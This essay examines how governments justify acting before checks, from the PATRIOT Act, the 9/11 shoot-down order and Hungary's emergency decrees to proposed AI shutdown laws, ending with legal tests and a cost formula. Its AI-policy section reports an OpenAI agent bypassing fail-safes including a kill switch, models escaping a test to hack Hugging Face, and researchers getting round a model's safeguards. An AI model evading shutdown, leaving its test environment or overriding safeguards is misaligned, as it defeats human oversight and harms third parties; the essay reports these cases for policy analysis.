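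| Terrorism Act, UK, 2006 | 90 days' detention of terrorism suspects | 28 days |

He explains this as bargaining. Urgency puts pressure on both sides, and the more impatient side makes the larger concessions. When a White House negotiator objected to the expiry dates in the PATRIOT Act, Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, asked whether the president would veto the bill over them. The negotiator admitted he would not. Individual legislators can also resist more safely than a president can, because voters blame the president for the next attack but spread any blame for Congress over hundreds of members.

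Fear does not push everyone in the same direction. Vermeule cites a psychology experiment in which reminding people of their own deaths raised support for the PATRIOT Act and extreme military action among conservatives but not among liberals. He thinks a frightened public can also overreact to the danger of government abuse, and calls this a "libertarian panic".

These are good arguments against the idea that urgency always favours the executive, but weaker evidence that legislators grant about the right amount of power. Vermeule admits that requests are a poor guide to what officials want, because negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. The clearest defeat, the British government's loss of the vote on 90 days, came where there was most time for scrutiny, four months after the London bombings of July 2005 and after weeks of public argument about the proposal. Vermeule also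 counts only laws passed within a year of a major attack, which leaves out the Protect America Act of 2007. Congress passed it in August amid warnings of an attack and largely on the administration's terms.

The comparison also covers each law only up to the day it passed. In September 2001 Congress removed the reference to future aggression from the authorisation of force and, minutes before the vote, refused to add the words "in the United States". But presidents later stretched the law well beyond the September 11 attackers. In 2006, more than four years after Congress had bargained over the original text of the PATRIOT Act, a secret court accepted that the Act allowed the bulk collection of telephone records. There is therefore better evidence that legislators rarely panic than that officials rarely abuse the powers they are given.

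### The shoot-down order of 11 September 2001

Deference to officials should be easiest to defend when they have only minutes to act. On 11 September 2001, the American military had nine minutes' warning of the first hijacked plane, the most it had for any of the four, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sept. 11, Minute by Minute*. The times below are Eastern and come from press accounts of the 9/11 Commission's findings and from *We Have Some Planes*, the chapter of its report that reconstructs the morning.

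| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.46 a.m. | Two fighters in Massachusetts get the order to take off, seconds before American Airlines 11 hits the World Trade Center |
| 9.03 | United 175 hits the second tower |
| 9.09 | Fighters at Langley, Virginia, go to battle stations; air defenders know of no other hijacking |
| 9.37 | American 77 hits the Pentagon |
| 10.03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
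| 10.07 | Air defenders learn that United 93 has been hijacked |
| 10.10 to 10.18 | Vice President Dick Cheney authorises fighters to shoot down hijacked planes |
| About 10.30 | The order reaches the regional air defence centre |

The first fighters took off without waiting for authority, after the general in charge of continental air defence told his subordinate to launch them and "get authorities later", but the pilots had no location for the plane they were meant to find. Civilian air traffic managers knew from about 9.34 that United 93 had been hijacked, but nobody told the military until it had crashed. Its passengers had learned about the World Trade Center from telephone calls, and at 9.57 they attacked the hijackers.

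Missing information was therefore the obstacle for all four planes. But the Commission estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10.13 and 10.23 if it had flown on. By then the air defenders knew about it but had no order to fire. Cheney said President Bush had approved the shootdown policy in an earlier call. American RadioWorks' *The Shootdown Order* notes that there is no record of that call, and that Joshua Bolten, the White House deputy chief of staff, suggested Cheney ring the president to confirm. Military commanders then took about fifteen minutes to pass the order down, according to American RadioWorks' *The Hijackings*. Officers at the regional centre did not give it to the pilots over Washington because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out.

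If the passengers had not fought back, the lack of authority might have mattered a great deal. But all of the delay was inside the executive, so more deference from judges or Congress would have saved no time. An agreed rule on who could give such an order and how it should reach pilots might have saved ten minutes or more. Posner and Vermeule's side can still point out that the existing rule for hijackings was useless that morning, because it assumed that hijackers would want to negotiate and that the chain of command would have time to consult.

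Acting fast on bad information was also dangerous that morning. Cheney was acting on reports of a plane 80 miles away, then 60, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Gave Order to Shoot Down Jets*, but United 93 had already crashed. At about 10.30 officials in his bunker heard of another hijacked aircraft only a few miles out, and he authorised fighters to destroy what turned out to be a medical helicopter. For a time he wrongly believed that his orders had brought down a couple of aircraft, Fox News reported. A faster chain of command might have stopped United 93, but it might also have led fighters to shoot down the helicopter and kill its crew.

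### Hungary's emergency law of March 2020

A government has days or weeks to respond to an epidemic. If infections double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them about fivefold. Britain's official Covid-19 inquiry estimated in 2025 that locking down a week earlier in March 2020 would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, nearly half the total. The estimate comes from a model and could be far off, but few people now doubt that waiting led to more deaths.

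Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary declared a "state of danger" on 11 March, which let it rule by decree. Under the constitution, each decree lapsed after fifteen days unless Parliament extended it. On 30 March Parliament passed a law, by 137 votes to 53, that kept the decrees in force until the government ended the state of danger. Parliament could withdraw its consent, but Orbán's party held two-thirds of the seats. The law also made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods that hampered the response to the epidemic.

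Opposition parties had asked for an end date. The virus justified letting ministers close schools without a debate, but writing an end date into the bill would have taken almost no time. Defenders of the bill correctly said that nobody knew how long the pandemic would last, but that uncertainty was a reason to renew the law every few months as evidence came in.

Parliament ended the law's special powers in June 2020, after about eleven weeks, and the government's supporters said this proved its critics wrong. But the government declared a new state of danger that November, as infections rose. In May 2022, with the pandemic emergency about to end, Orbán announced another because of the war in neighbouring Ukraine. The opposition said he wanted the new emergency so that he could avoid consulting Parliament, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Magyar cancels state of emergency in Hungary* (2026).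 His government then issued more than 170 war-related decrees, as Erkul Dayanc (2026) reported in *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*.

Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026 after sixteen years in power, and his successor, Péter Magyar, let the emergency end on 14 May. A new law made some of its measures permanent or carried them over, including limits on shops' profit margins, rules on fuel prices and some wider police powers, according to Alo.rs' *Mađar ukinuo vanredno stanje koje je uvela Orbanova vlada!* (2026), a Serbian report citing the Budapest Times. In September Magyar's government extended a separate "state of crisis" over mass migration, in place since 2016, to 31 December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) says the conditions that could justify it are absent. In November the European Commission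 acknowledged that the emergency regime was over but still had concerns about corruption safeguards and judicial oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026).

The missing end date in Hungary's emergency powers explains less of what followed than critics expected in 2020. The later emergencies had expiry dates, but a loyal majority kept extending them. An end date would still have been worth having in March 2020, though it restrains a government only if enough legislators are willing to let the powers lapse. Hungary's legislators let them lapse only after voters had replaced the majority.

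### Why the famous cases mislead

The Gulf of Tonkin and Iraq are poor evidence that officials who claim to have no time are usually wrong, because people remember some kinds of case much better than others (the *selection problem*). An urgency claim can be true or false, and officials can act on it or wait, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Officials act at once | Officials wait |
|---|---|---|
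| The danger is real and near | The disaster never happens, and few people hear of it | A catastrophe, after which investigators find the warnings |
| The danger is false or distant | A scandal if the action was costly, otherwise soon forgotten | Nothing happens, and nobody records it |

The record could be distorted if historians write more about false alarms than about averted disasters. Suppose officials claim urgency 100 times, act every time, and are right 80 times. If historians write about nine in ten of the false alarms but only one in ten of the averted disasters, readers will find 18 false alarms and 8 averted disasters. They might conclude that 69 per cent of such claims are false, when the real figure is 20 per cent.

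Officials do sometimes prevent disasters. In December 1999 Jordanian police arrested a group planning to attack a hotel and tourist sites around the new year. Two days later an American customs inspector grew suspicious of a nervous driver arriving by ferry from Canada and found explosives in his car, meant for Los Angeles airport. Far fewer people remember these cases than remember Iraq's missing weapons. The Los Angeles case also shows how hard it is to credit urgency for preventing an attack, because the inspector was doing her ordinary job and knew of no special alert.

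The summer of 2001 is an example of the table's other neglected case, in which the warnings were sound and officials did too little. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told the 9/11 Commission that "the system was blinking red". On 10 July an FBI agent in Phoenix warned headquarters that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools, and suggested checking the schools. Managers did not act on his memo before the attacks. On 6 August the president's daily brief included an item headed "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". The Commission concluded that the domestic agencies never mobilised and had no direction or plan.

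Officials had some excuse. Most of the reports pointed to attacks abroad, none gave a date or a target, and warnings look clearer once people know which ones were right. But most of what officials failed to do, such as visiting flight schools, tightening airport checks and sharing the names of suspects, needed no new power. One case does support the argument for wider powers. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a suspicious flight student, and wanted to search his laptop, but FBI headquarters thought the evidence fell short of what the surveillance court required.

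The record is also distorted in officials' favor. They keep many of their false alarms secret, as the NSA did with the Tonkin intercepts, and advertise successes, as the CIA did with its interrogations. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, so neither critics nor defenders of deference can say how often urgency claims are false.

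## Claims of urgency and emergency powers in AI policy

Since nobody knows how often claims of urgency are false, people have to judge each one on its own evidence. Claims about artificial intelligence (AI) are hard to judge because speakers use the same words for two situations. Sometimes they mean that AI is improving so fast that laws must change within months or a few years, and sometimes that a particular system is doing harm and someone must stop it within hours. Evidence that the law is falling behind doesn't show that an official must act before a judge can hear the case.

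### Months and hours

In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, wrote that AI would improve rapidly "over the coming months" and that governance had to keep pace, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later warned that AI-driven botnets (networks of hijacked computers) could take over the internet within six to twelve months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who is drafting an AI safety bill with two Republicans, told Semafor that it was time "to act now and not wait". No evidence has emerged that any of them privately expects more time, so there are no grounds for calling their claims manufactured, though they may be wrong and Anthropic has a commercial interest in what the rules say.

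If forecasters are right that dangerous systems will arrive in nine months, legislators would still have time to hear witnesses and read the text, because an ordinary British bill takes about ten weeks. The forecast is therefore a reason to start legislating now, but not to skip stages. It also doesn't specify which model will cause harm, or on what day. An official who wants to switch off a model without a hearing needs to know what that model is doing, how soon people will be hurt, and why its developer can't or won't stop it.

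A legislature can pass a law before an emergency that lets the state act quickly during one. An AI shutdown law written in calm conditions will probably be better than one written during an attack, just as a rule agreed in advance for shooting down hijacked planes might have helped on 11 September 2001. Evidence about the next few years can therefore justify passing such a law, but not using it on a given day. A trend is also a bad trigger for emergency powers because it has no obvious end. If steady improvement in AI counted as an emergency, the emergency would last as long as the improvement did.

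In the lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, imagines a foreign government using AI to attack the power grid. Within hours the president invokes several emergency laws, and AI systems start to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The crisis ends within 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. Rozenshtein thinks presidents were restrained in the past mainly because emergencies ended, and that AI could keep the threat permanently high. He also warns that competition with China could become a standing excuse for skipping debate. His scenario is hypothetical, and courts may be less compliant than he expects. Four months after the lecture, the Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs he had cited as an example of presidential power.

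In *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California cited AI agents that had hacked companies, in some cases undetected for months. He called for a swift response but claimed no emergency power. He gave a state agency 59 days to recommend changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for the most powerful models, and until May and December 2027 to set up two schemes for independent auditors.

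### Senator Sanders's "national emergency"

On 2 December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency" and demanded immediate action from Congress. He warned of an unprecedented threat to the economy and the possible loss of many millions of jobs. The speech had no legal effect, because only a president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). His bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, had not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, when the new Congress meets.

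The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* reported that Sanders had called on Donald Trump to act. But in the passage it quotes, he asks Congress to act, and the "Mr. President" in the speech is how senators address whoever is presiding. Sanders used the language of emergency to ask for ordinary legislation, which members could debate, amend and reject, and not for any power that would let an official act before explaining why.

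Sanders explained the harm and the remedy more clearly than the deadline for acting. He said that AI was advancing at "a pace once thought unimaginable", but the quoted passages give no date after which a pause would come too late. He cited polls in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities and 81 per cent thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. These polls measure support for a law rather than how soon the country needs one. He also said he would "rather be safe than sorry" and admitted in the speech that AI might turn out safely without new safeguards, a doubt that officials who manufacture urgency usually hide.

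The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that a premature emergency declaration could be a "boy who cried wolf" moment if a real AI emergency, such as a widespread cyberattack, came later. It also argued that requiring government approval for new technology would prevent the best outcomes along with the worst. It said governments should decide now how to limit their own powers in an AI emergency.

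The warning about crying wolf is plausible, but Cato offers no evidence that a senator's speech would make people ignore a later alarm. One of its examples of earlier alarms about technology, the Y2K bug, also works against it. The bug threatened computer systems at the start of 2000, but programmers had spent years fixing it, so the lack of major failures does not show that the alarm was false. A better reason to avoid the word "emergency" is that, although Sanders can't use the 1976 Act, a president who wanted its powers for some purpose of his own could quote a leading opponent as agreeing that the emergency existed.

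### Orders the government has already issued

The US government has already restricted AI companies without any law written for the purpose. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier.

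Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The method let the model identify security flaws and show how to exploit them, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day.

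Officials had some reason to hurry, since anyone who learned the method could have used a model that was already open to the public. But the order fit the danger poorly. It did not apply to American criminals, who could have used the same method, and in practice it also stopped every law-abiding customer. The fit was poor partly because the department relied on export-control law, which governs who may receive sensitive technology. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. The public doesn't know how soon officials expected attackers to use the flaw, so outsiders can't tell whether officials overstated the urgency.

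In an earlier dispute, Anthropic wanted to stop the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous lethal warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon refused to accept the limits, according to Faegre Drinker's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence and Other Developments*. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked the designation, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. An appeals court in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions, according to MeriTalk. The administration defends the designation as a lawful national-security measure. Whoever is right, the case shows that officials can use a security power against an AI company during a contract dispute, even when the dispute does not concern a dangerous model.

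The clearest use of emergency powers in the name of AI concerns electricity. On 20 January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency, partly on the grounds that the country's lead in technology depends on a reliable energy supply. Three days later he told business leaders at Davos that AI would require the United States to double its energy supply, and that he would use the declaration to approve power plants for data centres quickly. Demand for electricity really was rising after many years of little growth, and in December 2024 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, had warned that more than half of the continent faced a raised risk of shortages over the next decade. But a decade is enough time for Congress to change the rules on building power plants.

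The Energy Department used a 1935 law that lets it order power plants to run during an emergency. On 23 May 2025 it ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before it was due to close. A week later it issued a similar order for two units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia. For the Michigan order, it relied on NERC's summer assessment, which found that the Midwest might run short of power if demand was unusually high. The regional grid operator had already secured enough capacity for a normal summer, and Campbell's owner had bought a gas plant as a replacement. Eddystone's grid operator, however, supported the order there.

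The department's best argument is that a dismantled plant can't return to service, so the closing date was a real deadline for anyone who thought the plant might be needed. That justifies a short delay while officials check the forecast. But the department renewed the 90-day Campbell order in August and again in November, so a measure for one hot summer continued into the winter. The department's own study, published in July 2025, warned that outages could increase a hundredfold by 2030, partly because of data centres. It assumed that 104 gigawatts of plants would close and that only 22 gigawatts of new capacity would be dependable. Even if those assumptions are right, a forecast for 2030 does not show that Michigan was about to run out of power in 2025. Michigan's attorney general and environmental groups challenged the Campbell order in a federal appeals court. Because each order lasts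 only 90 days, it may often expire before judges can rule on it.

### The case for a purpose-built shutdown power

Supporters of new shutdown laws can cite the June order in their favor. If officials are going to restrict dangerous models anyway, a law that sets out when and how they can do so would probably do less damage than an improvised use of export controls.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut one down when it malfunctions or escapes human control. The worry has some basis, since Tom's Hardware describes an OpenAI agent that bypassed several fail-safes, including a kill switch, until someone stopped it by hand. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says powerful systems can "go rogue" or resist human intervention. His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel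 Moran of Texas, wants AI to keep advancing and thinks people must remain able to control what they build.

A company that can stop its own model may not want to. Shutting down a popular product costs money and angers customers, and executives may hope the problem is smaller than it looks. Outside auditors may not be enough, because the companies usually pay them. A staff member at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, argues that government must always keep the authority to act when private checks fail.

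Mistakes with this power would also be easier to correct than many in earlier emergencies. A judge can restore access to a model a week later, but can't undo torture or easily bring back a prisoner sent to El Salvador. Under Lieu's bill, officials could slow a model, disable one of its capabilities or suspend particular accounts before resorting to a complete shutdown, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains. A mistake could still do serious harm if a hospital or a power company relied on the model, and the bill directs regulators to consider that risk.

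These are good reasons for a government to have some such power, and they also show its limits. An order under Lieu's bill would go to the company, which would have to carry it out, so it would add little when the company is already trying to stop its model. It also would not reach copies on computers outside the company's control. The power would matter most when a company refuses to act, which is when California's proposed shutdown power would apply, according to CalMatters.

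### Who could order a shutdown

By December 2026, the competing proposals included two bills in Congress with detailed emergency powers, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Anthropic had also circulated a private draft, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
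| Trigger | An incident that has already occurred, such as a system sabotaging its own shutdown, or unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million of damage | A "present or impending" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, near-term risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes control |
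| Who decides | Secretary of homeland security | Secretary of commerce | A federal judge, when the Commerce Department asks |
| Courts | An appeals court can review an order afterwards | No review of a provisional order, except on constitutional grounds; a district court can review a final one | A judge must approve first |
| Duration | No end date | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable on a new finding | No limit in the published summaries |
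| Other review | The company can ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours; Congress gets a report | A hearing within 30 days of a request; notice to Congress within 3 days | Registered evaluators assess companies regularly |

The Kill Switch Act requires the secretary to find that an incident has happened, which is harder to exaggerate than a forecast. But the list of incidents includes a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that could cover a customer-service program that started giving refunds nobody had authorised. The secretary also does not have to find that the incident is continuing or that more harm is near, although the response must be proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy". The secretary could therefore issue an order weeks after the danger had passed, and it could stay in force until the department or a court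 lifted it.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has the opposite weakness. It sets a high threshold of harm but defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending", without specifying how near an impending risk must be. A secretary who believed that a model would probably enable a catastrophe next year might call that risk impending, and could then use a power meant for threats only hours away.

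Obernolte and Trahan compensate with more checks. The secretary must first give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. The government must justify the order at the company's hearing, and it can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts. An inquiry could later use the written explanations to test the claim of urgency. But a company could still lose the use of a model for up to 45 days before any court could consider whether the facts supported the order. If the danger is a matter of hours, the government needs to act before a judge rules, but that doesn't justify delaying the court's review for six weeks.

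The Act would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would stop officials from using export controls for that purpose, as they appear to have done in June.

Anthropic's draft is the most restrictive, and the company has an obvious interest in making itself hard to shut down. The draft would also override some state laws, and Baker Botts notes that no disclosed incident has come near its thresholds of harm. Anthropic told Politico that these were "sensible policies" it had advocated since June. Requiring a court order need not slow the government down, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. In that case the judge would depend on the government's evidence, as with the proposed torture warrants,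 but could hear the company a few days later and reverse the order.

Two other proposals are less detailed. On 18 November Newsom published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations that state officials developed with four outside experts. It would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommends a power to cap the use of AI to design more capable AI. Because a cap would respond to a trend rather than an incident, the state would have time to consult and publish reasons before imposing one. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority".

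The next day three members of Congress released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise due process and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Don Beyer, one of the three, said Congress should act swiftly but get it right, and that they were still taking advice on the text. In both cases the legal drafting will matter more than the announcement, because a phrase like "immediate danger" restrains officials only if someone else can check how they apply it.

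### The kill-switch bill and the breach at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days later, but the copy on Lieu's website bears a drafting stamp of 13 July. Politicians often have a measure ready when an alarming event occurs, as British officials admitted about anti-terrorism bills. Here the earlier date is to the sponsors' credit because it shows that they were not improvising, though it also means that they did not design the bill around the breach.

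It's doubtful whether the Act would cover that breach. Its definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers attack or probe their own systems. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation of its models' hacking abilities. The Act also applies only to companies that offer the technology to outsiders, and one of the models involved had not been released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out.

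A government lawyer could argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and agents attacking another company's servers have left that environment. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* also distinguishes the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, from the unreleased one. But OpenAI would reply that a test that goes wrong is still a test. In an emergency, that dispute could take up the hours the law is supposed to save. The sponsors could prevent it by stating that the exclusion ends when a system leaves the test environment.

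Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, when the bill would lapse. He says that "it can be done in a lame duck session", the weeks between an election and the new Congress. The deadline comes from the congressional calendar rather than the danger, and Lieu would lose little by missing it, because his party will control both chambers from January and he will be one of its leaders in the House. He can fairly say that another breach might happen before a new bill passes. The shutdown rules would be due 90 days after enactment, so a two-month delay would postpone them from about March to about May. It would also give a committee time to settle what counts as testing and when an order should end.

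### How soon the government would hear

A government can't stop an incident within hours if it learns about it two weeks later. California's existing reporting law, SB 53, sets two deadlines, according to the text published by Counsel Stack and an analysis for the California State Assembly. Newer proposals differ widely.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Developers, to the state emergency office or, in urgent cases, to an authority such as the police | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
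| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers, to the Department of Homeland Security | 15 days |
| California's November recommendations | Developers, to government agencies | 48 hours for critical safety incidents |
| FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft | Independent evaluators, to the Commerce Department | 72 hours after finding an imminent risk |

SB 53 separates urgent incidents from the rest. The Kill Switch Act does not, although the shutdown power it would create is the one that most needs early warning. A company could comply with the bill by reporting a loss of control on the fifteenth day, when a shutdown order might be pointless. A company could report sooner, or officials might hear from the victim first, but supporters want the power for cases where a company refuses to cooperate.

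Longer deadlines do have an advantage, because early reports are often wrong. In the Gulf of Tonkin, Washington acted on the first accounts of a battle before anyone had checked them. A company that has 48 hours to report may know little more than that something odd has happened, and an official with a new power might treat its guess as fact. The 24-hour rule in SB 53 reduces this risk by applying only when lives are in danger. The Kill Switch Act could adopt a similar rule, with a fuller report due on the fifteenth day.

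Even a 24-hour deadline starts only when the company knows what its system has done. Hugging Face announced the breach a week before OpenAI said its models were responsible. During that week, the government might have had the power to order a shutdown without knowing which company should receive the order.

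## How to test a claim that there is no time

Long before anyone worried about AI, governments argued about how little time must be left for them to be justified in acting first and explaining later. Diplomats and judges have since turned those arguments into tests, and most of these tests apply to rogue computer programs as well as to gunboats.

### Tests that diplomats and judges have used

On the night of 29 December 1837 a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River, set fire to the American steamer *Caroline* and killed at least one man. The boat had been supplying rebels on an island in Canadian waters, and Britain called the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", a line lawyers still quote as the *Caroline*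 formula. He said Britain also had to prove, among other things, that warning the people on board was impracticable or useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that they did nothing excessive.

Lord Ashburton, the British envoy, accepted the test in 1842 and argued that the raid had met it. In 1946 the judges at Nuremberg applied it to Germany's claim that it had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing. They checked the claim against Germany's own planning records and found that the planners had wanted, at most, to prevent an Allied occupation at some future date, not to stop an imminent landing. They also refused to let Germany alone decide whether it had needed to act.

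Webster's formula, read literally, would rule out almost any planned operation, because planning involves deliberation. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed instead weighing how immediate and probable an attack is, whether it belongs to a continuing pattern, how much damage it would do, and whether there is likely to be a later and less harmful chance to stop it. He thought a government could call an attack imminent without knowing where it would happen. This is realistic, because terrorists hide their plans, but outsiders can hardly check a claim that gives no place or date.

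The European Commission of Human Rights had to decide what counts as an emergency in the Greek Case. Army officers seized power in Athens on 21 April 1967, five weeks before an election, and suspended basic rights on the ground that a communist takeover was imminent. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands brought a complaint. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state suspend some rights in an emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and in its report of 1969 the Commission set four conditions for one:

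- The emergency must be actual or imminent.
- Its effects must involve the whole nation.
- It must threaten the continued organised life of the community.
- It must be exceptional, so that the ordinary restrictions the Convention allows are plainly inadequate.

The Commission put the burden of proof on the Greek junta and decided, by ten votes to five, that the emergency it claimed had not existed. It found evidence that neither the army nor the police had seriously expected a communist rising in April 1967, and it thought the police could have dealt with the strikes and street protests. The decision came two and a half years after the coup and did not end the junta's rule. Greece left the Council of Europe, and the officers stayed in power until 1974.

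After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the British Parliament let the home secretary detain foreigners without trial if he suspected them of international terrorism and could not deport them. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), nine judges of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, heard the detainees' challenge. Only Lord Hoffmann held that there was no emergency of the kind the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Seven others accepted that there was an emergency, some with doubts, but still ruled against the measure. The power did not apply to British suspects, who were also part of the threat, and it let foreign suspects leave for another country, where they could go on plotting. Lord Walker would have upheld the measure.

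The judges had not read the secret intelligence, because the attorney general declined to ask them to. They largely took the government's word that there was an emergency, but they could see without the intelligence that the power did not fit it. Even when a court can't check how near a danger is, it can check whether the measure fits the danger the government describes.

### Four questions

These tests suggest four questions to ask of any official who says there is no time:

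1. When will the harm become irreversible?
2. How long would a check take?
3. What can officials do in the meantime with the powers they already have?
4. Do the scope and duration of the new power match the window?

An official who claims there is no time should be able to say when it will be too late to prevent the harm, and why. Officials often give the date of something else. Supporters of section 702, for example, gave the day the statute would lapse, not the day collection would have to stop. An official who can't give a time may still be right about the danger, but hasn't yet shown that anyone should skip a check.

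How long a check takes depends on what people need to find out. Captain Herrick needed a few hours of daylight to learn whether there was wreckage in the Gulf of Tonkin, while the full story took forty-one years to come out. People making an emergency decision usually need only the short check.

People tend to skip the third question, which is the Greek Case's fourth condition. Existing powers only have to keep the problem from getting worse while someone investigates, even if they can't solve it. For example, a grid operator can postpone a plant closure by a few weeks, and the police can hold a suspect for a day or two.

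The last question, which the British judges asked, is whether the danger justifies the order. A danger measured in hours can justify an order that lasts for days. If officials want an order that lasts for months, they should have to show that the danger will last that long, and by then there will have been time to check.

### When it pays to act before checking

A simple formula shows how the answers fit together. Suppose officials can either act now or check first and act only if the claim proves true. If they act now and the claim is false, they impose a cost, C, for nothing. If they check first and the claim is true, part of the harm becomes unavoidable while they are checking. Let L be the whole harm, q the share of it lost during the check, and p the chance that the claim is true. Acting at once costs (1 − p) × C on average, and checking first costs p × q × L. Officials should therefore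 act before checking only if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × C

In an invented example, the claim is 30 per cent likely to be true, the threatened harm is 100 units, and acting on a false alarm does 10 units of harm. Acting at once does 0.7 × 10 = 7 units of harm on average. Checking first does 0.3 × q × 100 = 30q, where q is the share of the threatened harm that can no longer be prevented after the check. The two are equal when q is 7 ÷ 30, or about 0.23, so officials should act before checking only if the delay would make more than about 23 per cent of the harm impossible to prevent.

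If the harm builds up evenly over ten days, that threshold gives officials about 2.3 days for checking. If the harm comes all at once, as with a bomb, q is zero until the last moment for prevention and one afterwards, so officials can keep checking until they have only enough time left to act. In an epidemic, infections multiply, so each day's delay does more harm than the one before.

The threshold moves a great deal with the other numbers. The table keeps the harm at 100.

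| Chance that the claim is true | Lowest q that justifies acting first, if a false alarm costs 10 | If a false alarm costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | Never |
| 30% | 0.23 | Never |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.025 | 0.125 |

"Never" means that q would have to be more than 1, which is impossible. At a cost of 10, the result is "never" whenever the claim is less than about 9 per cent likely to be true.

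The formula rests on several assumptions that fail in real cases. It assumes that acting works. If acting at once would save only half of what a delay would lose, the threshold in the first example doubles to about 0.47. It also assumes that the check is free and gives the right answer, that acting later does no more harm than acting now, and that people can measure lost lives and lost liberty in the same units. It allows only two choices, but a stopgap under existing powers can bring q close to zero and decide the question. Some acts, most obviously torture, remain wrong whatever the numbers.

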